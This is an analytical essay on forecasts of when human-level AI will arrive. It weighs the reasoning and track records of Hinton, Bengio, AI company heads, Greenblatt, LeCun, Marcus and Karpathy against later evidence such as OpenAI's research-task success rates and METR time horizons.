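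new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here N is the number of copies, g₁ is the gradient calculated from the first copy's data (how its error would grow if each weight were increased), and η sets the step size. The copies are still identical afterwards, and each has in effect learned from all the data.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains are wired the same way and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. A physicist has to explain quantum mechanics slowly in words, and the student has to rebuild the knowledge for herself. Hinton compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. The second doctor would notice patterns that don't show up in a thousand cases.

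Copies of a model can learn faster by sharing gradients, but 10,000 copies don't learn 10,000 times as fast as one. If each copy trains on a random sample of the same kind of data, averaging N gradients reduces the random error by a factor of √N, which is 100 for 10,000 copies. Sharing helps most when the copies train on different kinds of data, as they would if each one were used in a different hospital.

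Hinton's other argument was about how much a network can store. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports him saying that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 holds "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person. Hinton suggested that it might have a much better learning algorithm. He meant backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. If GPT-4 holds 200 times as much knowledge as a person in a hundredth of the connections, it stores 20,000 times as much per connection.

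This calculation overstates the machine's advantage, since it counts mostly facts found in text, while a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and recognise faces. The brain also has much less experience to learn from. An 80-year-old has lived for about 2.5 billion seconds and has about 40,000 brain connections for each second, whereas a language model has far fewer connections and reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. Backpropagation may be better at storing a lot of experience in a small network, while the brain may be better at learning from limited experience.

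Hamilton also reports Hinton's reply that, once trained, a system like GPT-4 can learn new things very quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a school student does. The comparison is fair for learning within a conversation. But GPT-4 scored zero on storing new long-term memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it did not keep what it learned that way.

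Both arguments are good reasons to think that AI can eventually surpass people, because neither implies that progress will stop at the human level. They are much weaker as evidence about dates. Researchers could copy the small digital networks of the 1980s just as exactly, but those networks were nowhere near human ability. The arguments do remove one possible source of delay, because if backpropagation is good enough, nobody has to spend time, perhaps decades, discovering the brain's learning method. Researchers would still need time to build and train better systems, and Hinton's comparison with the brain can't show whether that takes five years or forty.

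Hinton probably based his dates more on what GPT-4 could do. He told it that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. It advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow. Hinton hadn't expected it to solve this, and he compared its reasoning to that of a person with an IQ of 80 or 90. He learned from the puzzle that his idea of what such models could do was out of date, but he learned little about how fast they were improving, which would require comparing several models over time.

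Some of his later reasons are more directly about the speed of AI progress. In 2025 he cited models that work through a problem in words before answering. He said on Firing Line that AI had begun to improve AI and was writing almost all the code at Anthropic. (Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was over 80% of the code it merged.) 虎嗅网 describes how he used GPT to return to an idea he had thirty years ago. GPT designed and ran the experiments in minutes, where they would once have taken a week, but he still had to choose the problem and interpret the results. If those tasks take up most of a researcher's time, faster experiments bring human-level AI forward by less than the time saved on each experiment suggests.

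### Bengio's range

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, signed both of the well-known 2023 open letters about AI. In his essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published that May, he argued that brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle be as intelligent as people. A computer that learned as well as a person, he wrote, would surpass people because it would have advantages such as speed, memory and fast communication with other computers. Like Hinton's argument from copying, this is about what AI could eventually do and doesn't show how soon human-level AI will arrive.

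Elsewhere, in the summer of 2023, Bengio estimated that such AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, the same range as Hinton's, but with at least 90% confidence. On 25 July he told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers who had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, himself included, now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He was most worried that it might take only five years, because governments and safety researchers would need longer than that to prepare.

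Bengio's 90% range of 5 to 20 years is a much stronger claim than Hinton's, because it leaves at most a 10% chance that AGI arrives before mid-2028, arrives after mid-2043, or never arrives. Leahy gave AGI before mid-2028 a 30% chance by itself. Leahy's figures also imply a chance of about 24 to 30% that AGI will not have arrived by mid-2043, so Bengio was more confident than Leahy that AGI would come within twenty years but thought it less likely within five.

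That is a lot of confidence for someone who had just changed his mind by decades. His previous expectations had been badly wrong, by his own account, and the evidence that corrected them was less than a year old. People's 90% ranges for hard questions also tend to contain the answer much less than 90% of the time. A wider range that allowed more for very early and very late dates would have suited his evidence better.

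According to Nolan, Bengio was warning in 2025, as Hinton was, that AI could outsmart people and take over, and he felt guilty about helping to invent the technology. That autumn Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that major dangers from AI could arrive in five to ten years, and that people should prepare in case they came sooner. Counted from 2025, his 2023 range would have been roughly 3 to 18 years. He had dropped the late end of that range, unless he was only giving the dates early enough to worry about. The two forecasts also may not be directly comparable, because a dangerous AI need not be human-level in every respect.

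### What their expertise adds

Experts in neural networks are well placed to judge whether a limitation of the networks is permanent. Hinton spent decades disagreeing with researchers who said they could never reason properly, and he turned out to be right. Hinton's opinion should count for a lot when somebody argues that human-level AI is impossible because networks only store statistics about words.

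When human-level AI arrives also depends on how much companies spend, how quickly chips improve, and how much harder each advance is than the last. Knowing how backpropagation works doesn't help much in predicting these. Hinton was already one of the world's leading experts when he thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, so his expertise is compatible with both his old estimate and his new one.

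Hinton has made few forecasts with dates. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. Nolan wrote in 2025 that AI had shown signs of reaching human-level skill in diagnosis, so Hinton may have been more accurate about AI's abilities than about how hospitals would use it. Portfolio reports that he now thinks an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, such as an attack that shuts down the financial system for a week, could happen in 2026 or 2027. This forecast will be easier to check, but he gave no probability, so the absence of such an accident by 2028 wouldn't prove him wrong.

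Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went much further in September 2026. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, he said that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong, and that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. Huang is wrong about the main forecast, since its 5-to-20-year range only begins in May 2028. He has a better case against the 10 to 20% risk of human extinction, the number he was discussing, because Hinton himself had called his 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover a "wild guess" in 2025. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting a particular event, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is a good reason to take a rough estimate of a disaster seriously, as long as the true risk isn't a hundred times smaller, but it doesn't justify trusting a forecast date.

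A reversal by a former doubter is better evidence than another warning from someone who was always worried. Suppose Hinton once gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within 20 years and later gave 75%. His odds would have risen from 1:9 to 3:1, a factor of 27, so whatever he saw should have been 27 times as likely if human-level AI was close than if it wasn't. GPT-4 would have to be remarkably strong evidence to justify that change by itself. More likely, he had also found a mistake in his old reasoning, which assumed that AI had to learn the way brains do. Other people can examine that mistake, so his explanation is more useful than the fact that he changed his mind.

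Hinton and Bengio arrived at the same range, but they have known each other for decades and reacted to the same few models, so Bengio's reversal adds less evidence than an independent one would. Reporters also had more reason to write about experts who had become frightened than about those who had not, so a newspaper reader in 2023 would have overestimated how many had changed their minds.

Hinton's departure from Google made his warning more credible to many people. In a Twitter post quoted by VentureBeat, he said he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and on Firing Line he counted himself among the experts who had made sacrifices to warn the public. He has also said he left because he was 75, had begun to forget things when he programmed, and wanted to watch more Netflix. He gave up less by retiring than a mid-career researcher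 would by resigning. His departure can't explain his shorter timeline, because he gave CBS the "20 years or less" estimate while he still worked at Google.

Hinton changed his mind in 2023 after trying GPT-4 and thinking about how it learned. By November 2026 he was also relying on what company insiders and Christiano had told him. They may well be right, and insiders know about models that the public hasn't seen. But Hinton's agreement isn't separate confirmation of the insiders' dates, since he got much of his view from them.

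## Dates given by the heads of AI companies

The heads of the AI companies were already giving dates in public in 2023, and some of those dates have now passed.

### What they said in 2023

In May 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a Wall Street Journal conference that AGI could be just a few years away, maybe within a decade. Later that month OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. In July OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how to control superintelligence, which the company said "could arrive this decade". The team's four-year deadline was for the safety work and was not a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

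Elon Musk, who launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, said that superintelligence was five or six years away. In November he told a New York Times conference that AI was less than three years from being able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology. Jensen Huang said at the same conference that AGI would come within five years if it meant doing about as well as a normal person on tests of intelligence.

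Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the only one to give a probability for AGI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October that it had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in August that AI might pass for a well-educated person in conversation within two or three years.

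| Who and when (2023) | Event | Date | Probability | Condition | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, May | AGI | Within a few years to a decade (by May 2033) | "Could" | None stated | Open |
| OpenAI, May | AI surpasses experts in most fields and does a large corporation's work | By May 2033 | "Conceivable" | None stated | Too vague |
| OpenAI, July | Superintelligence | By about 2030 | "Could" | None stated | Too vague |
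| Musk, July | Superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | None given | None stated | Open |
| Amodei, August | AI resembles a well-educated person over an hour's talk | August 2025 to August 2026 | "Could" | No slowdown for safety | Met |
| Legg, October | AGI | By 2028 | 50% | None stated | Open |
| Musk, November | AI can write a Rowling-quality novel, discover new physics or invent technology | By November 2026 | None given | None stated | Too vague |
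| Huang, November | AI matches a normal person on intelligence tests | By November 2028 | None given | AGI means passing such tests | Open |

Most of these forecasts are hard to prove wrong. OpenAI said only that superintelligence could arrive, so its forecast would not be proved wrong if that hadn't happened by 2030. Hassabis also used the word "could", but he gave a range of dates, so AGI arriving in 2045 would count against his forecast.

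The deadline for Musk's November forecast passed a few days ago, but the forecast can't be scored because he joined his three examples with "or". One AI-designed gadget would satisfy it, while a reader who took the novel as the test could reasonably say he was wrong. His March 2024 forecast was clearer. He said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. That was wrong, if only because the best models that year still couldn't store new long-term memories.

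Whether Huang's forecast comes true depends on which tests he meant. GPT-4 had passed a mock bar exam eight months before he spoke, so AI was already ahead of most people on written exams. GPT-5 still scored well below an educated adult on the broader tests that Hendrycks and colleagues used. Nobody has published a score on those tests for the models of late 2026, and the period Huang's forecast covers has two more years to run.

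### Amodei's educated human

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked Amodei when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei said it depended on the threshold, but that an AI that seemed "like a generally well educated human" after an hour or so of conversation "could happen in two or three years". He said the main thing that would prevent it was a slowdown for safety reasons, whether companies chose one or governments imposed it.

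He based this on scaling laws, which he said can sometimes predict a model's average error to several significant figures. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold, and he also expected faster chips and better algorithms. He saw no kind of task on which the models had stopped improving.

Amodei agreed with Leahy that nobody can predict when a particular skill will appear, but he thought steady progress often lay behind the apparent jumps. Successive models' chance of getting a sum right might rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, yet all three models would score zero on a test of 100 questions. If progress stayed steady, two more tenfold gains would raise the score to about 10%, which would look like a sudden breakthrough. Researchers who tracked the underlying probability would get some warning of it.

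Amodei suspected that the kind of AI he had forecast for two or three years' time would not yet threaten human survival, and he said it might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He said those thresholds could come "at various times after that" and gave no dates for them. A few minutes earlier, he had said of a similar list that he suspected "they will all come within a few years", which could mean within a few years of 2023 or within a few years of each other.

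Patel asked Amodei why an AI that could pass for an educated person wouldn't replace one at work. Amodei said that to speed up AI research, a system has to add something to the work of the thousand or so best people in the field, and a good generalist adds little. He also said that companies take a long time to fit a new tool into the way they work, even when it could do the job in principle.

He also gave a separate forecast for biological weapons. The week before the interview, he had told the US Senate that models might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years, and he told Patel that the chance "could be 50-50". Out of context, that figure could easily be mistaken for his probability of human-level AI.

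Amodei's forecast about conversation came true. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who held five-minute text conversations with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona. These conversations were much shorter than the hour in Amodei's forecast, but Patel, whose question had prompted it, judged in 2026 that the forecast had been basically accurate. The forecast would hold up less well if the judge were an expert determined to unmask the machine, as in Samotsvety's test, but Amodei had described only a conversation with an ordinary person.

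AI had not taken over most AI research by November 2026, when OpenAI reported that people were still central to its own research. The economic threshold is harder to judge because Amodei didn't say how big a change would count as serious. On weapons, Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI now rates its newest models High for biological and chemical capability. That rating is a reason for precautions, but it doesn't prove that a model could enable an amateur to carry out an attack.

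In another interview with Patel in 2026, Amodei said that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is large for a forecast of two or three years, because a two-year delay would roughly double the time he predicted.

### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Amodei later made a much bolder forecast. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

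In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He found that the company had worded it in several ways. In the 2024 essay, Amodei said powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in a set of recommendations that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post announcing the recommendations said "we expect" them in late 2026 or early 2027 and attributed this to the essay, although the essay gave 2026 only as a possibility.

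Anthropic also told the White House that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt read that as perhaps an 80% chance. If the chance per year were constant from March 2025, 80% by January 2029 would mean about 62% by July 2027. If the chance per year rose over time, as it would if most of the work still lay ahead, the figure for July 2027 would be lower. He concluded that about 50% by early 2027 was a fair reading.

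The definition doesn't specify what powerful AI could automate, so Greenblatt proposed three things:

- It could carry on AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- It could do nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company in most of the relevant fields.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter of that work in the United States.

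If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the prediction as false. AI research is the easiest of the three to check, at least for people who work at the companies.

Greenblatt also worked out what should happen before March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He thought real progress was about four months behind the scenario, which left 27 months of its events to fit into the remaining 17 months, so he shortened its timetable to about 60% of its length.

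| Date | What Greenblatt thought the prediction required |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI completes most engineering tasks that take a day; research engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Most tasks that take two weeks; almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Most tasks that take many months; about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
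| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress much faster than the trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Extending METR's trend, Greenblatt expected models at the end of 2026 to complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. He halved these task lengths for real work inside a company, which he thought was harder than METR's tests. His own forecast for December 2026 was similar to the March 2026 row of the table.

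He didn't expect AI's help with research to close the gap in time. He estimated that making engineers ten times as productive would speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%, since engineering is one input among several. He also allowed one to four years between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI. The objection he took most seriously was that AI had hardly been able to do extended software work eighteen months earlier, so a trend based on so little history might not mean much.

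The evidence since then is mixed. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest METR can measure reliably. Greenblatt's conversion halves that figure, which gives a working day. By that measure, AI reached the milestone set for March 2026 roughly on time, and months before he expected.

But OpenAI has since published success rates for its researchers' actual tasks, and they are much lower. In October 2026, its agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Greenblatt's table required agents to complete most many-month tasks by September. OpenAI's figures should count for more than METR's because they come from the kind of work Greenblatt was asking about, although they are for OpenAI's agents and not Anthropic's. Amodei said in 2026 that powerful AI hadn't arrived, and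 that everyone would know if it had. The prediction is formally open until July 2027, but for it to come true, AI would now have to advance by several of those milestones in about seven months.

One of Amodei's shorter forecasts has already failed. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. That October, Greenblatt concluded that AI hadn't reached 90%, though the answer depends partly on what counts as code. Even at Anthropic, AI wrote a little over 80% of merged code in May 2026. The share rose as Amodei predicted, but his date for 90% was at least eight months too early. Reaching 90% would also have mattered less than it sounds, because Anthropic's staff estimated in 2025 that Claude made them only 20 to 40% faster when it was probably already writing most of their code.

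### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on a livestream that the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki called these "internal goals" and said the company "may be quite wrong" about the dates. In another statement, OpenAI said it was "pretty confident" that AI would make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. This is a much weaker claim than an automated researcher by March 2028, and it is the one to use as a forecast.

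OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. In the six months before the report, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed had needed at least one human intervention. An outsider can't tell from this whether OpenAI met its goal or chose a definition that it had already met.

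OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), of 18 November, gives success rates for tasks that agents did on their own. From March to October the rate rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. One way to extend these trends is to assume that the log-odds of success,

ln(p / (1 − p))

keep rising at the same rate, where p is the success rate. Both rates would then reach about 92% by March 2028. Agents would be reliable on most tasks that fit into a working day, but a research project takes months, and somebody has to choose it. The trend may also flatter the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's own caution that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

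Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI's staff told the company that agents still lack research judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

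People still come up with most of the key ideas, but AI now helps with some of them. According to Infobae, the researchers who handled the main training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, credited people with every central idea they could name. They said they worked out some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, the November model, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change.

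OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), a safety document, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public at that level, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The tests included finding out why real experiments at OpenAI had failed, training a small language model faster, and improving an existing model within a fixed budget. OpenAI's safety framework defines "High" as giving each researcher about as much help as a very good mid-career engineer would. In a survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to such an engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The framework's next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research, which is close to OpenAI's goal for 2028.

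If AI were already speeding up research a lot, models should be improving faster. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch's own estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, which could reflect some acceleration or ordinary variation between companies and periods. OpenAI has met its intern goal by its own criteria, but it is not yet known whether it will meet its 2028 target.

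### Salesmanship and inside knowledge

People who distrust these dates point out that executives benefit from giving early ones. An AI company has to raise enormous sums years before it makes a profit. An investor who wants a 30% annual return will pay about six times as much today for a payoff three years away as for the same payoff ten years away. An early date also helps with recruitment, since a researcher who believes the decisive work will happen by 2028 has a reason to join now.

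Palazzolo notes in *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* that OpenAI gave its dates on the same day that it announced its corporate restructuring and a revised agreement with Microsoft. The timing is only weak grounds for suspicion, because OpenAI would probably have held a public question session around such a big change anyway.

The executives' defenders reply that company heads know more than outsiders do. They see models before release, as Leahy did with GPT-4, and they know how much computing power their companies have ordered. This helps them forecast the next year or so, but it can't help much with a date ten years away, because they can learn very little about 2033 from seeing next spring's model.

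Being wrong can also harm executives. In the United States, someone who knowingly misleads investors can face a fraud claim, and a missed date damages the speaker's reputation. These risks are small for most of the forecasts from 2023, because an honest mistake isn't fraud and a claim that something "could" happen is almost impossible to disprove. Anthropic took a bigger risk by saying "we expect", because critics could hold it to that forecast.

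Some of the companies' actions are hard to explain as salesmanship. Fortune (2026) reports that on the weekend OpenAI declared its intern goal met, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, and that Amodei also called for a slower pace that month. A sceptic can answer that rules often suit large companies, which can afford to comply with them. Actual pauses are better evidence than calls for one, but a company can give up less in a pause than it seems to. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power those models used in the training OpenAI tracked fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

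Executives may also be sincere but biased toward early dates, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies. Fraud laws would not deter this bias, since it involves no dishonesty.

Legg's forecast helps separate these explanations because he first made it before most of the money came into AI. In a blog post at the end of 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, he gave a lognormal forecast for human-level AI with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. The median works out to 2027. Because AGI had not arrived by October 2023, that median would have moved to about 2029, so his 50% chance by 2028 was only about a year earlier than his old forecast implied. Google's purchase of DeepMind and the start of the language model boom, both of which came between the two forecasts, don't seem to have moved his date much. Self-selection could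 still explain his forecast, since he already held this view when he was building the company.

Researchers at Anthropic see much the same models as Amodei but do less of the fundraising, so comparing their forecasts with his is another useful test. Greenblatt knew of nobody there except Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder, with timelines as short as the official one, though he thought many expected powerful AI only somewhat later. This suggests that access to unreleased models explains most of the gap between forecasts at Anthropic and those outside it, and something else explains the rest. An anonymous survey of employees would be much better evidence than one outsider's impression.

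A company's spending is also evidence of what it expects. In a 2026 interview, Patel and Amodei discussed why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if AGI was imminent. Such caution suggests that the company's working probability for 2027 is well short of certainty. It doesn't prove that the forecast is insincere, because a company can expect AGI in 2027 and still refuse a bet that would bankrupt it if AGI came in 2029.

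Executives who believe their dates could publish what they expect to see six and twelve months before those dates, as Greenblatt asked Anthropic to do. Someone who only wants to impress investors would avoid this, because a missed milestone would discredit the forecast early. OpenAI has partly done this by setting its intern goal and publishing success rates. Such figures are still easy to exaggerate when others report them. OpenAI reported in September that its agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day its staff worked, and Fortune described this as three days of "research output".

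Outsiders may soon be able to check some of the companies' claims. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company as independent assessors. Their job is to examine the models' alignment and OpenAI's safeguards, not its timelines. But if they can see unreleased models and talk to staff, they would be well placed to judge whether OpenAI's researchers actually expect the March 2028 date to hold, and they could share their findings if their agreements let them publish.

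## Researchers who expect decades or doubt the present methods

In 2023, many researchers thought the dates that company heads predicted were much too early, and many still do. They make three claims that people often treat as one: that human-level AI is a long way off, that language models can't reach it, and that "AGI" is too vaguely defined for anyone to predict when it will arrive.

A person can hold one of these views without the others. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long rejected language models as a route to human-level AI. Yet in October 2024 he said his preferred alternative would take years to get working, "if not a decade", which is compatible with Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years. Two of the views also conflict, since anyone who thinks "AGI" has no definite meaning has no grounds for saying it is decades away.

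### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and it takes in what it has already written before choosing the next. LeCun argued in 2023 that this makes long answers unreliable. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

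(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has almost none. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage at the same reliability. In posts copied in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training could lower the error rate but said it could never eliminate the problem. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

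The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) similarly accepts the algebra but treats whether real systems can recover from their errors as an empirical question.

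Recovery makes a big difference. Suppose that at each token a correct answer goes wrong with probability a, and a wrong answer gets repaired with probability b. Over a long text, the chance that the answer is on track settles at

b / (a + b)

If a is 0.1% and b is 1%, the result is 91%, however long the text is. LeCun's formula is the special case where b is zero.

Models now write long drafts before they answer and can correct mistakes in them. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If a solution took 50,000 tokens and every mistake were permanent, that score would require a rate of about one mistake per 2.5 million tokens. The model more plausibly makes mistakes much more often and fixes them.

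Mistakes are easiest to correct in mathematics and programming, where a model can check a calculation or run the code. LeCun's argument is stronger for work where mistakes don't show until much later. The discussion on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* covers a subtler version, in which each mistake makes the model's output less like its training data. That could make later mistakes more likely, but text can be unlike the training data and still be true.

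### Planning, vision and the physical world

LeCun also argued, independently of the formula, that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, has no model of the world, and can't plan. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on his July 2023 talk at MIT, describes a system that would use a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then search for the actions that best achieve its goal. It would do this search while in use, whereas a language model learns its behavior in training.

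The point about computation is much weaker now. A model still uses a fixed amount of computation per token, but it can use more in total on a harder problem by writing more tokens.

LeCun's argument about data is harder to dismiss. He compared the roughly 10^13 tokens used to train a language model, which would take a person 170,000 years to read, with the 10^15 bytes that a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes. At about two bytes per token, the child has received 50 times as much data. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checks his figures and finds another estimate of the optic nerve's data rate that is ten times lower. By that estimate, the child has received only about five times as much data, and much of what a child sees is repetitive. People born blind also grow up intelligent, so the quantity of visual data can't be essential. But children learn how objects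 behave by handling them, and text is a poor substitute for that.

In May 2023, LeCun said that language models of the current type had a very short shelf life of about five years, according to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023). At Davos in January 2025, he gave them three to five years, which moved his deadline from 2028 to between 2028 and 2030. Hinton's range moved similarly when he restated it. LeCun's deadline has not passed, but the leading companies would have to change methods very quickly for him to be right about 2028.

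### LeCun in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models and has raised $1.03 billion. He now has a financial reason to say that language models will fail, although he was saying it years before he founded the company.

LeCun's wording has varied. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models will become more useful for code but won't lead to human-level intelligence "at all". In June 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he conceded that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". He also said there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". This contradicts Anthropic's forecast for early 2027.

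He has also made some concessions. The notes on his May 2023 talk list reasoning, planning and arithmetic among the things language models are bad at. By October 2026 he accepted that they excel at programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said this was because those tasks involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do new tasks without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

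The teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how the physical world works, so the comparison understates how much experience driving takes. It still shows that something is missing, because self-driving companies have collected far more hours on the road than any teenager and their cars haven't matched human drivers everywhere.

On 30 November IT之家 reported a narrower claim, that training on written text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. That could be true without ruling out the current leading models, which also learn from images and trial and error. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called Amodei "deluded". LeCun's lack of worry is a separate issue from when AGI will arrive, since someone could expect it next year and still think it safe.

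### Marcus's predictions and bets

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has criticised neural networks for decades, published seven predictions about GPT-4 on Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before its release. He expected it to make foolish errors, reason unreliably, invent facts, and produce output that other software couldn't depend on. He also said that it would not be AGI, that making such models safe would remain an unsolved problem, and that language models would be only one part of any eventual AGI.

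He was largely right about GPT-4. But he was describing one model's faults and didn't say how long they would last, so his predictions are compatible with AGI arriving in 2028 or 2060. His prediction about connecting the model to other software has held up least well, because programmers now routinely let models operate their tools.

In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not pass three of five tests by the end of 2029. The tests included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Musk didn't take the bet. In December 2024 Marcus made a smaller bet, for charity, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

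Three of those ten tasks are writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, and making a Nobel-caliber discovery, so Brundage can't win with the seven more ordinary tasks alone. Marcus could win even if AI does most things as well as a competent professional. His bets are good evidence that he doesn't expect AGI by 2027 or 2029, but not that he expects it to take decades.

### Karpathy's decade

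Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led the software for Tesla's self-driving cars. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He used OpenAI's early definition of AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

Karpathy thought companies were wrong to call 2025 the year of agents, since it would take a decade to make agents that worked like an employee. Existing agents couldn't remember what people told them from one day to the next, and they were poor at using computers. He had also found them little help in writing an unusual program, because they kept producing code that resembled what other people had written.

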